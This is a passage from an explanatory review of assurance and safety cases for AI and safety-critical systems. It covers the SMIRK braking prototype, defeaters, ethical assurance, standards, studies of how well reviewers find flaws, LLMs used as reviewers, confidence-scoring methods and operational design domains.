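2. A neural network examines the camera image and decides whether the object is a pedestrian.
3. A second model, the anomaly detector, rejects images that look unlike the training data.
4. If the object passes both checks and a few common-sense rules, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The team identified two hazards. The system could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something that isn't one, which they call ghost braking. Missing a pedestrian is more severe, but the driver can still brake, whereas a driver can do almost nothing about ghost braking.

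The main claim in the assurance case is that the pedestrian-recognition component meets its safety requirements within its operational design domain. That domain is deliberately limited to a straightforward rural road in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this small domain, the case needed all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes. The evidence includes a test on 208,884 simulated images that were not used in training.

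| Requirement | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test results | 2.3% |

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but the last row is doubtful. The written requirement allows two or more misses in only 1% of runs, while the results table applies a limit of 3%. The measured rate of 2.3% meets the second limit but not the first. One of the limits may be a mistake, but readers can notice the mismatch only because the team published both.

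The team also ran the whole system in a simulator, using 25 pedestrian scenarios chosen to cover the main pairings of conditions among 2,430 possible combinations. SMIRK braked in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and braking barely slowed the car. Both count as passes because the test requires only that SMIRK brake. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 13 scenarios with objects such as cones and cubes.

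### A gap in SMIRK's figures

The anomaly detector cut false detections within 80 m from 330 to 23, as intended. But it also rejected many real pedestrians, raising missed detections over the same distance from 210 to 2,972.

| Pedestrians, at all distances | Missed without the anomaly detector | Missed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 54 | 2,600 |
| Women | 74 | 87 |

Almost all the additional misses were men, and the figures by distance show that these misses occurred close to the car. Men make up a third of the pedestrians in the images. If the same is true within 50 m, SMIRK missed between 8% and 9% of the men at that distance, which is above the 7% limit. This is not visible in the overall figure of 3.2%, just as the drain fault is not visible in the overall AUC.

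Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, the group they considered most troublesome, and found that SMIRK met them. Their log of known errors covers partly hidden pedestrians, distant children and the anomaly detector's weakness at very close range, but it has no entry for men. The practical effect is uncertain, since SMIRK braked in every pedestrian scenario, but one safety requirement is to identify pedestrians regardless of appearance.

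The researchers acknowledge other open questions. They worked entirely in a simulator and warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They gave every simulated pedestrian the same radar signature, and say that more realistic ones might have changed the results. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what, which a reviewer of a real assurance case would want in order to know who had made each judgement.

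### Two kinds of defeater

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, distinguish two kinds:

- **An undercutting defeater** shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, although the claim may still be true. The high proportion of drains in the test images undercuts the AUC of 0.87.
- **A rebutting defeater** is evidence that the claim is false. The AUC of 0.77 for patients without a drain rebuts the claim that the model is accurate enough for emergency patients.

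In practice, the first often leads to the second. Someone notices the drains, doubts the test score and asks for a new test, which shows that the model falls short.

Writers of assurance cases have little reason to look for either. They set out to show that a system is safe, which makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports existing beliefs. Bloomfield and Rushby propose Assurance 2.0, a stricter method that includes searching for defeaters. It has four main elements.

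**Steps in the argument should be deductive where possible.** If a test score supports a claim only when the test images are representative, the case also needs to claim that they are representative and give evidence for it. Early in a project, the writer may not have that evidence and can mark the gap with a placeholder claim until it is available.

**Evidence must distinguish a claim from its opposite.** Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure by Kemeny and Oppenheim for this. If C is the claim and E the evidence, the weight of the evidence is:

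(P(E if C is true) − P(E if C is false)) / (P(E if C is true) + P(E if C is false))

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, close to 0 for useless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Suppose the claim is that the X-ray model has an AUC of at least 0.85 on untreated patients. The table uses invented probabilities.

| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Weight |
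|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of at least 0.85 on all test images | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| AUC of at least 0.85 on a sample of untreated patients | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

The first test provides almost no support for this claim, because a model that relies on drains would probably pass it too. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise rough judgements such as "high" and "low" instead of numbers, because the benefit comes from asking what one would expect to see if the claim were false.

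**The team records its search for defeaters.** Safety engineers already log hazards and what they did about each one. Under Assurance 2.0, they do the same for defeaters, which are doubts about the case. For each doubt, they must either show that it is unfounded or address it by changing the system or the case.

In a counter-case, the top claim is that the system is not safe, and the writer looks for evidence to support it. A radiologist with this task would have good reason to review the cases of collapsed lung that the model missed. A review of this kind revealed the drain fault in 2019.

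The search ends when the team has dealt with every doubt it knows of and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. This standard is demanding, but it can't cover doubts nobody has thought of.

A list of common defeaters can prompt ideas. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts published examples into seven categories. In one example, an uncalibrated battery monitor would undermine a team's claim that a drone has enough charge for a flight. The drain fault fits in another category, weaknesses in the evidence, which includes training data that omit relevant conditions, unsuitable metrics and tests that leave out difficult cases. The taxonomy is based on only six safety arguments from ten papers, including the researchers' own work on drones, so it is probably far from complete.

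### From safety to fairness

The same structure can support claims about fairness, privacy or respect for people's choices. Porter and colleagues propose a pattern for arguing that the use of a system is ethically acceptable as a whole. They define this to mean that nobody affected could reasonably object to its use in the intended setting. Four goals support the top claim:

- The system benefits the people it affects.
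- It does them no unjustified harm.
- It respects their ability to live by their own reasons and motives.
- Its benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly.

Transparency of the system and the assurance process supports all four goals. The fourth goal requires the writer to consider who gains and who bears the risk. Porter and colleagues illustrate the pattern with a hypothetical robo-taxi service in a city centre. The service could benefit passengers while putting the extra risk on pedestrians who never use it, and a case limited to the average risk would not show this. Porter and colleagues want the people affected to help fill in and check the argument, and they accept that this may change the pattern.

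The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, has developed a related approach for ethical goals. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) explains how to move from safety cases to cases about these goals, and discusses how to judge evidence for claims about values. The institute and the University of York have developed the *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform*, an open-source tool for building such cases as diagrams. *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* demonstrates the platform with two case studies on fairness and health equity. The institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* extends the approach to products such as wellness apps and wearable devices that record brain activity.

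Ethical claims are harder to settle with evidence, because people can accept all the data and still disagree about the conclusion. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a CV screener.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Shortlisted | 300 | 300 |
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants shortlisted | 280 | 280 |
| Share of qualified applicants shortlisted | 70% | 56% |

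In this invented example, the maker could claim that the screener is fair because it shortlists 30% of each sex. A qualified woman could object that a qualified man has a much better chance of being shortlisted. Both are right about the figures, but they disagree about what fairness means. In GSN terms, the dispute is about the strategy, so more testing will not resolve it.

Toulmin was interested in contested subjects such as ethics, where people may not agree on the premises. Rushby regrets his influence on safety cases, because in ordinary logic anyone who accepts the premises of a valid argument must accept its conclusion. That standard is reasonable for a braking system, but people often disagree about the premises for a CV screener, so Toulmin's model may suit ethical cases better than safety cases. The main benefit of an ethical case is probably that the maker has to write down which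 idea of fairness it chose and why, which gives applicants and regulators something specific to dispute.

### Where laws and standards call for a case

Britain requires safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore installations. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) reports that the practice has since spread to fields including healthcare, cars and high-rise buildings. According to Rushby, the US Food and Drug Administration had begun by 2015 to require safety cases from makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's body. In England, the 2018 versions of the health service's standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 require a clinical safety case report from the manufacturer of health software and from the organisation that deploys it.

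Porter and colleagues note that ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, requires a safety case because cars' electronics and supply chains are growing more complex. Newer standards deal with AI directly. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) report that the first three documents on AI and safety all call for an assurance argument: UL 4600 on autonomous products, ISO/PAS 8800 on AI in road vehicles, and ISO/IEC TR 5469 on AI in safety functions. A company has to follow a standard only if a law, a regulator or a customer requires it.

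The EU AI Act requires technical documentation but not an assurance case, and a provider can meet this requirement without explaining how the parts of the documentation fit together. Locherer and colleagues argue that a good assurance argument would help a notified body judge an AI safety component without retesting the whole system. They wrote about machinery before the 2026 amendment took most AI in machines out of the Act's direct scope, but a notified body examining medical software has the same problem.

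In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) want providers to build a case that links claims to evidence and states the residual risk. They want providers to update the case when the model, its data or its operating conditions change. They warn that assessors will first need a common template and vocabulary, and that developing these will take time and trials across many products and sectors.

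### Rules compared with arguments

The main alternative to an assurance case is a standard that lists what a developer must do. One such standard, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software on commercial aircraft. Rushby wrote in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, although some incidents had resulted from faulty requirements that the software correctly carried out. The standard does not explain why meeting its objectives makes software safe, so developers who want to use a new method have trouble showing that it is equally good. The 2011 edition suggests an assurance case as one way to show this.

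Learned behaviour fits badly into this approach. In conventional software, an engineer can trace each requirement to the code that carries it out. A pedestrian detector has no code that defines a pedestrian. Its developers supply examples, and training adjusts the millions of numbers that determine how the network behaves. Hawkins and colleagues call the distance between what people intend such a system to do and the requirements they can write down the "semantic gap". A rule could demand 93% accuracy, but which pedestrians, distances and weather conditions the figure should cover depends on how the detector will be used. Bisconti and Galisai add that some models give different outputs for the same input, and that small changes in the data can cause large drops in performance.

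An assurance case can be tailored to one system, but the maker then chooses the claims, the evidence and the reasoning that connects them. A committee of experts can debate a standard for years, and thousands of engineers later use it and report its weaknesses, whereas a custom argument may have no readers outside the company except one regulator's staff. Rushby considers this limited scrutiny the method's most serious weakness, since a few diligent readers may not overcome the writer's confirmation bias. Custom arguments are also hard to compare, so a hospital choosing between two X-ray products could receive two persuasive cases based on different thresholds and patients.

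Rushby recommends basing each case on a template that many experts have examined, which would combine some of the experience behind a standard with an argument about the particular system. AMLAS is such a template. A team can use it as a reminder to test whether the data are balanced and the model is robust, but the team still has to choose the groups to compare and act on the results. Borg and colleagues followed the template, chose sensible groups and published the figures for each one, but their log of known errors has no entry for the men.

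## Do reviewers find the flaws in an assurance case?

Reviewers find some of the flaws in an assurance case, but the few published counts suggest that one careful reader can miss half of them or more. Engineers seem to find more flaws when someone asks them why a system might be unsafe, though the evidence for this comes mainly from companies that use or sell the method. Almost all of it concerns systems without AI.

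### Two readers of the same safety cases

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, studied how often real safety cases contain bad reasoning. They chose three of the eight public cases they had found because people without specialist knowledge could follow them. Two of the researchers read each case separately, highlighted the steps they considered faulty and noted why. They then compared their notes and agreed on a joint list.

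| Safety case | What they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Joint list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically over Europe | 9 pages of diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Running European airspace as a single system | 2 pages of diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Swiss clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Some of the mistakes are easy to see once someone points them out. In the first case, four premises support the claim that the training of flight crews has a valid design, but three of them state only that somebody has specified parts of the training. In the second case, the writers argue that the whole airspace is safe if each region is safe. Both reviewers noticed that this argument leaves out what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the neighbouring region.

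The overlap between the two reviewers' lists allows a rough estimate of how many fallacies both missed. In the single-airspace case, A found 10 fallacies, B found 8, and 4 were on both lists. These counts match the opening section's invented example, so the estimated total is again 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. On that estimate, A found 50% of the fallacies, B found 40%, and about six remain undetected in two pages of diagrams.

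These counts are so small that a difference of one changes the estimate considerably. It would be 27 if both reviewers had found three of the same fallacies instead of four, and 16 if they had found five. The reviewers also belonged to the same research team and drew on the same literature about fallacies, so they probably tended to overlook the same things, which would make 20 too low. Some fallacies were also harder to find than others. Only Reviewer A, who had more training in logic, noticed the four irrelevant premises.

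The same calculation for the aircraft-spacing case gives 15 × 18 / 4, or about 68, but this figure mostly reflects how the reviewers counted. One faulty inference appears 15 times in that case. B marked every instance, while A marked the first few and then stopped. If the repeated inference counts once, A found 12 different fallacies and B found 4, and that inference is the only one on both lists. With only one shared fallacy, an estimate of the total is close to a guess. Even so, the reviewers clearly noticed different things, much as the ALTAI assessors did. A and B also each marked two passages as ambiguous, and they chose different passages.

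Greenwell and colleagues examined the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, and how well a case is argued does not settle whether its system is safe. The two airspace cases were also preliminary. The researchers alone judged what counted as a fallacy, and they later agreed that one of A's three objections to the waste case was mistaken.

Their study produced a list of 33 common fallacies for reviewers to look for, and one of them, the unrepresentative sample, describes the drain fault. A reader with no medical knowledge could notice that the X-ray maker gives no support for its assumption about its test images, and ask for evidence. But if the maker then shows that the images match emergency patients in age and sex, the argument will look complete, and only someone who knows when doctors insert drains is likely to object.

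### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. An official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave and published in 2009 covered the aircraft's safety case, which BAE Systems had largely drawn up for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the accident.

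Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case for the Nimrod would have identified the fire risk and that the crew would not have died. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, whose job was to give independent advice, endorsed the work without reading the reports. According to the review, the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork.

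This is one example, and investigators examined it because the aircraft had crashed. Nobody keeps a comparable record of the fires that good safety cases prevented. But the Nimrod safety case shows that a document can pass through several organisations with most of its hazards unresolved. An outside reader could see that by reading the reports, without expertise in fuel systems.

### Do the makers look only for support?

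Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that engineers who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to pass over evidence that it isn't. Her objection applies well beyond the Nimrod. Engineers who write the case after finishing the design also have a strong reason not to find anything that would force them to change it. Leveson would have them look for ways the system could be dangerous.

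Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, ran an experiment on whether the notation used for a safety case affects the structure of the argument people write. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, later described the result as "some evidence" that using the Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias, because the analyst sets out to find an argument that the system is safe. However, a biased argument does not always mean that the engineers have missed a hazard.

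Other safety engineers have disputed the objection. In a 2014 mailing-list exchange, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, Peter Ladkin argued that any such bias would affect people equally under other forms of certification, since they assess the same kinds of documents. White (2014), who had written several safety cases, accepted that an author sets out to argue for safety, but replied that an author can claim only what the evidence supports. In another message, a contributor doubted whether anyone can identify confirmation bias without first knowing whether the system is safe.

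Ladkin's reply helps a regulator choose between safety cases and another procedure, but it is little help to a hospital that wants to know whether this case has missed something. The opportunities for bias may also differ, because a standard fixes its objectives in advance, whereas whoever writes a safety case chooses its claims. White's reply assumes that authors can tell what their evidence supports, but the maker of the X-ray software could sincerely believe that an AUC of 0.87 supports its claim about emergency patients.

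Independent review is the traditional remedy for confirmation bias. Bloomfield and Rushby regard competent outside reviewers as a good defence, but note that they are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end. They therefore want the makers themselves to search for defeaters, or reasons for doubt, throughout development.

### What engineers find when they look for doubts

Between 2010 and 2016, BlackBerry QNX prepared six assurance cases for an operating system for safety-critical products such as cars, and each satisfied the auditors who decided on the system's certification. For the 2018 certification, the company's engineers used eliminative argumentation, in which they record every reason they can think of to doubt that the system is safe and then try to rule each one out. Hobbs, who reported the results for the company, writes that this uncovered more than 20 problems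 the earlier cases had missed. Some took so long to fix that the company sent the certifier 13 requests for permission to resolve them later.

Changing the question seems to have mattered. QNX requires its programmers to publish the results of an automatic code check with each change they submit for review. In earlier years, the programmers said they followed this rule when asked, and a random audit supported their answer. In 2018 they were asked whether they could think of any time they had not followed it. Some then said that colleagues did not always publish new results when they resubmitted a change after a review. This had bothered them for some time but had never seemed serious enough to report.

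Another doubt was whether the errors that the company deliberately introduces into the core of the operating system during tests differ from the random ones that occur in real use. The engineers could not rule this out, so they made the tests more realistic. The drain fault is the same kind of problem. A reviewer at the X-ray company might learn more by asking "On which patients would this software do worst?" than by asking whether the team had tested it on a suitable range of patients.

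This is a company's account of its own work, with no comparison group. Anyone taking a fresh look at the product might have found some of the problems, and a few may have arisen after 2016. Hobbs acknowledges that auditors could have found all the published examples without the new method, but they had several opportunities and did not find them.

Viger, Joyce and colleagues (2025) describe a search for doubts more fully in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*. They wrote an assurance case for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, near Geneva. If a beam becomes unstable, this system must steer it out of the ring within 400 microseconds, before it damages the machine.

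Four people built the case from public documents in about three months. The work took 91.9 working days in total, including review. The finished argument had 506 elements, of which 105 were defeaters. Five more engineers checked it for consistency and quality, and then three senior CERN experts reviewed it.

The team initially listed 15 doubts that the documents either did not resolve or did not explore. The CERN experts explained how the design dealt with five of them. They confirmed that the other ten were relevant and that the public documents did not cover them in detail. CERN may have dealt with some of these ten internally, so the study does not show that the collider had ten unknown dangers.

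Viger and colleagues also calculated how well their search had worked:

- **Precision**, the share of the doubts they had raised as relevant that the experts confirmed, was 102 out of 102, or 1.
- **Recall**, the share of all known relevant doubts that they had raised, was 102 out of 108, or 0.94.

The experts supplied the six missing doubts. They added one entirely new doubt, turned three of the team's claims into doubts, and judged that two doubts the team had dismissed were relevant.

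The recall of 0.94 and the airspace reviewers' 40% to 50% measure different things. At CERN, the experts read a finished list and added what they thought was missing. Nobody searched for hazards separately, so the 108 exclude any hazard that everybody overlooked. People who read a long, competent list may also add fewer hazards than they would have listed from scratch.

The conditions were favourable too. The collider was already running and its designers had documented it well, and Viger and colleagues expect lower figures for less mature systems. Three of the four people who built the case worked for Critical Systems Labs, which specialises in assurance cases and makes the software they used. The company had also audited parts of the protection system for CERN years earlier, so the team started with more knowledge than most reviewers have.

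The study still shows one way to find connections between the parts of a system, which the single-airspace case had ignored. Each team member wrote the argument for one subsystem. One claim was that the absorbers could safely take a beam, but this holds only if the beam has its normal density, which a different subsystem monitors. The team found six such links between branches of the argument, all by discussing doubts that they could not resolve by looking at one subsystem alone.

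Knowledge of the system also mattered. The team had dismissed three doubts as irrelevant, but the CERN experts disagreed with the team about two of them. An engineer reviewing the X-ray case could similarly dismiss a question about treated patients as a matter for the hospital.

### Language models as reviewers

A safety case for air traffic control can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, which makes automated review attractive. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review four published assurance cases, including one for a self-driving system and one for a pump that delivers painkillers. Each model reviewed every case against four criteria, such as whether the evidence supports the claims. It did so five times with each of three styles of instruction, for a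 total of 960 reviews across the four models.

The models gave each case a score from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). Their average scores were similar, between 2.5 and 3.75, but they disagreed about individual cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 if raters agree no more often than by chance. Kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15.

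Some comments were useful, such as DeepSeek-R1's observation that nothing in the pump's safety case supported the claim that the design prevents overdoses. Others referred to parts of the argument that do not exist. The models were also instructed to list all the duplicate labels in a case, which ordinary software could find easily, but they sometimes missed some.

Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the flaws in these cases, so they could not calculate accuracy or a false-alarm rate. Instead, one of the researchers rated every review for how informative, coherent and useful it was. Step-by-step instructions improved the average rating for informativeness from about 3.2 to about 1.5, where 1 is best. But an informative review can still miss a flaw. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still need to check and refine the reviews. Much more capable models have since replaced the ones they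 tested, so these results are a poor guide to what a language model can do in late 2026.

Language models may be better suited to suggesting doubts than to writing arguments. Viger and colleagues point out that a model can create confidence in a false conclusion by inventing evidence. If it invents a doubt instead, somebody has to spend time dismissing it. In a separate study of six assurance cases, including the one for CERN, they report that practitioners found the models' suggestions helpful and that engineers considered a wider range of doubts when using them.

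Other researchers have found that models produce defeaters similar to those people find. This is an encouraging sign of quality, but a reviewer gains most from the doubts that people overlook. Many false alarms would also be a problem, because an engineer who has dismissed 50 irrelevant suggestions may not read the next one carefully.

### Attempts to score an argument

Some researchers have tried to express confidence in a whole argument as a number. An analyst estimates how far to trust each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the estimates into a score for the main claim. Bayesian belief networks use linked probabilities. Methods based on Dempster–Shafer theory keep separate scores for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The simplest method takes a weighted average.

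The choice of formula can greatly change the result. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each of the three main goals of the X-ray case: that the model is accurate enough, that doctors catch most of its mistakes, and that the hospital runs the tested version. The reviewer then hears about the drains and lowers the first figure to 10%. The average falls only from 90% to 63%, because the two high scores offset the low one. Multiplying the three figures gives 8%, which is much closer to what a sensible reader would conclude.

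Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, looked for failures of this kind in 12 published methods. They first reproduced each method's own worked example to check that they understood it. They then changed the example but kept its weights and settings as far as possible, so that nobody could accuse them of misusing the method.

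Graydon and Holloway extended one example, taken from a Dempster–Shafer method, from two hazards to 21. For each of the first 20, the evidence was a mathematical proof that the designers had eliminated the hazard. The method accepts an argument if its sufficiency score is clearly higher than its uncertainty score.

| Version of the example | Sufficiency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| All the evidence is good | 0.801 | 0.099 |
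| One of the 20 proofs is almost worthless | 0.765 | 0.096 |
| The system has a bad record in operation | 0.777 | 0.096 |
| One proof is almost worthless, and the analyst lists the other 19 hazards as one | 0.079 | 0.868 |

In the second and third rows, the method accepts an argument that any engineer would want to investigate. The last row describes the same system and evidence as the second and differs only in how the analyst groups the hazards, but the method rejects the argument.

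Other methods failed in their own ways:

- One gave 89.5% confidence that a system was safe when the analyst was 85% confident that the list of hazards was complete. Graydon and Holloway lowered the 85% to 0.1%, and the result was still 86.4%.
- Another asks whether there is information about the competence of the people who compiled the list of hazards. Records showing that they were hopelessly incompetent would count in their favour.
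- A third considers how often a system fails separately from how severe its failures are. It gave the same result for a system whose worst failures are extremely rare and one whose worst failures are common.

Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the 12 methods. For the other three, they found no worked example that they could reproduce or usefully change. Later papers misreport this finding. Viger and colleagues write that three methods failed, while Bloomfield and Rushby write that all 12 did.

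These may be extreme cases, and Graydon and Holloway accept that the scores could still be better on average than unaided judgement, but they found little evidence for it. The designers of one method tested it on 31 students, using the same data to set the method up and to check it. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation, and 13 agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate. Neither study compared the scores with what later happened to a system.

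Graydon and Holloway suggest better tests. Different analysts should give the same argument similar confidence scores, and different but acceptable arguments about one system should also score alike. Over many systems, accidents should be rarer where the scores were higher. Until a method has passed such tests, they see no good reason to rely on it in deciding whether to put a critical system into service. A numerical score could even do harm, because people may trust it more than a verbal judgement based on the same guesses.

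### Check the logic first

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, suspect that the scores failed because they were used both to express how strong the argument was and, implicitly, to establish that it made sense. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, people first check that every claim follows from the ones below it and that no open doubt could change the conclusion. Only an argument that passes this check receives a score.

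They propose two ways to calculate the score from the confidence in each supporting claim. The first multiplies the confidence figures. The second is more cautious and assumes that the doubt about a claim may be as large as the sum of the doubts about its supporting claims. With three supporting claims at 95%, multiplication gives 86% and the cautious rule gives 85%.

This would stop the worst of the masking. An almost worthless proof would count as an unresolved doubt, so the argument would fail the check and nobody would calculate a score. In the X-ray case, a reviewer's question about drains would block approval, however good the other evidence was. At the time of the paper, though, Bloomfield and Rushby had not yet tried their method on Graydon and Holloway's altered examples, which they planned to do once their software was complete.

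Bloomfield and Rushby also acknowledge that deleting a whole branch of the argument, along with its evidence, raises the score, because there are fewer figures below 100% to multiply. A person has to notice that the remaining argument no longer supports the conclusion. They therefore attach little meaning to the absolute values and use the scores mainly to compare versions of an argument.

Bloomfield and Rushby's answer therefore relies again on human readers to judge whether the reasoning is sound. The two airspace reviewers each found about half of the fallacies or fewer at this task. The stricter format should make gaps easier to see, but nobody has yet repeated the two-reviewer study with cases in that format to measure how much it helps.

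It is also hard to be highly confident in a long argument, because the probabilities of its claims multiply. Ten independent claims at 95% each give only about 60% for the whole. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies scoring to part of a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks. The researchers expect that high confidence will be very difficult to reach even for individual claims, especially those about uncertain future events. They add that an argument with several different lines of support for the same claim might reach higher confidence.

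A more modest use of scores is to find where an argument is fragile. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, treat the confidence figures as rough starting points and check how much the result changes when one figure changes. They tried this on an example case for a train control system, after recording who had produced and approved each piece of evidence.

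Their program flagged that one reviewer, Jane Green, had approved a 29-page report within three hours of receiving it. She had also approved almost all the other test reports, and doubting her approvals lowered confidence in the main claim by about 68%. The names and dates are part of the example, but the method could reveal a real weakness that the diagram doesn't show. In the X-ray case, it could show that every accuracy claim depends on the same set of test images.

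### Has anyone tested whether safety cases work?

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) found a great deal of research on how to structure, review and automate safety cases, but very little on whether the practice makes systems safer. An earlier review had collected seven claims about the benefits, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone. It relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Habli and colleagues regard published success stories from large projects as little more than detailed anecdotes.

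All three work at the University of York, where the Goal Structuring Notation originated, so they have a professional interest in a favourable answer, which makes their verdict on the evidence more credible. They reject some criticisms, such as the claim that companies write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously. They point out that researchers have not established the value of most other safety activities either, and that missing evidence does not show that safety cases fail.

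Little seems to have changed since. In 2025, Viger and colleagues knew of only a few attempts to assess the benefits in practice. The work they describe includes experience reports, worked examples, a survey and a student experiment. None of it compares a team that wrote a safety case with one that did not.

Part of this question would be fairly easy to study. The assurance case for the pedestrian-braking system SMIRK is public and has at least two known problems. One requirement appears with two different limits, and the error log does not mention the high rate at which SMIRK misses men. Researchers could recruit reviewers who have not read about these problems, ask one group to judge whether the case is convincing and another to argue that SMIRK is unsafe, and count how many in each group notice either problem.

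Testing the whole practice of using safety cases would be much harder. Habli and colleagues doubt that any company would pay to develop the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without. They recommend watching how engineers use safety cases and then comparing rival explanations of what the work achieves, including unfavourable ones, such as that safety cases take money from activities that would have done more good. For the X-ray company, the fair comparison is between what the safety case achieved and what the same money would have achieved by paying a radiologist to label drains in the test images.

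## Does an assessment still hold when the system or its use changes?

An assessment supports conclusions about the version of an AI system that the assessors examined, used in conditions like those of the tests. Those conclusions can stop holding if the provider changes the software, or if the same software is used for different patients, roads or job applicants. EU law requires a new assessment after some changes to a system, but its requirements are weaker when a hospital starts using unchanged X-ray software on a different kind of patient.

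### The conditions a system is built for, and the ones it meets

The operational design domain (ODD) comes from work on self-driving vehicles. The ODD for SMIRK, a braking prototype, limited it to rural roads in clear daylight. An ODD covers fixed scenery (such as the type of road), the environment (including weather) and moving things (such as other traffic). Stettinger and colleagues want to apply the ODD to every high-risk AI system, and they distinguish it from two other domains.

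| Domain | What it contains | Example for a car | Example for X-ray software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The conditions the system is designed for | Dry motorways in daylight | Adults standing at a fixed X-ray machine |
| Target operational domain (TOD) | The conditions it may meet where people deploy it | A country's motorways all year round | Everyone who arrives at one emergency department |
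| Current operational domain (COD) | The conditions at a given moment | Fog on this stretch of road | A patient lying down, with a portable machine |

The target domain is usually wider than the design domain, because no list of conditions covers everything that happens on a road or in a hospital. The current domain changes from moment to moment and can move outside the design domain without anyone noticing.

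Stettinger and colleagues also describe a system's "behaviour competencies", which are measurable abilities such as changing lanes. These abilities have to be considered together with the conditions, since the same lane change carries different risks on a motorway and in a town.

### Six steps to a yes or no

The assessment process that Stettinger and colleagues propose has six steps:

1. **Specify the target use.** The team describes the conditions and the abilities the system needs, and derives restrictions on use from them.
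2. **Plan disturbances and faults.** These test whether the system copes when something goes wrong, such as a failing sensor.
3. **Prepare data and scenarios.** Each item needs labels for the conditions and abilities it represents.
4. **Run the system** and log what it does.
5. **Calculate the metrics.** The team needs measures for all seven of the EU's ethical requirements, from safety to accountability.
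6. **Make the argument.** It has three parts: how much of the target use the tests covered, what the team knows about cases in which the system fails, and whether the residual risk is acceptable.

The outcome is yes or no. The team repeats the process whenever it extends or reduces the design domain, and Stettinger and colleagues would require a renewed certificate each time.

The third step is demanding, and it could expose the drain fault if someone thinks of treatment already received as a condition to label.

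The verdict also needs a threshold for acceptable risk. Stettinger and colleagues discuss three principles for setting one: the risk could be as low as reasonably practicable, no higher than that of a comparable existing system, or low enough that the system's benefits outweigh it. They use the last, called a positive risk balance, but admit that a meaningful threshold is hard to set before release. They give no figures, so two assessors with the same results could reach opposite verdicts.

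### The three residual risks, with numbers

Stettinger and colleagues define three kinds of residual risk that become important at different times. Each is the sum of a part for conditions and a part for abilities. In the table, BC stands for the competencies the system has, TBC for those the target use requires, and ∩ for the overlap between two sets.

| Residual risk | When it matters | Part for conditions | Part for abilities |
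|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Design | (TOD − ODD) / safety margin | (TBC − BC) / safety margin |
| Deployment | Release | TOD − ODD | TOD / (TOD ∩ BC) |
| Current | Each moment of use | COD − ODD | COD / (COD ∩ BC) |

The safety margin depends on how the team draws the boundary. If the team joins up the conditions that its tests have covered, the margin is 1. If it instead finds where the system fails and sets the boundary some distance short of that point, the margin is that distance.

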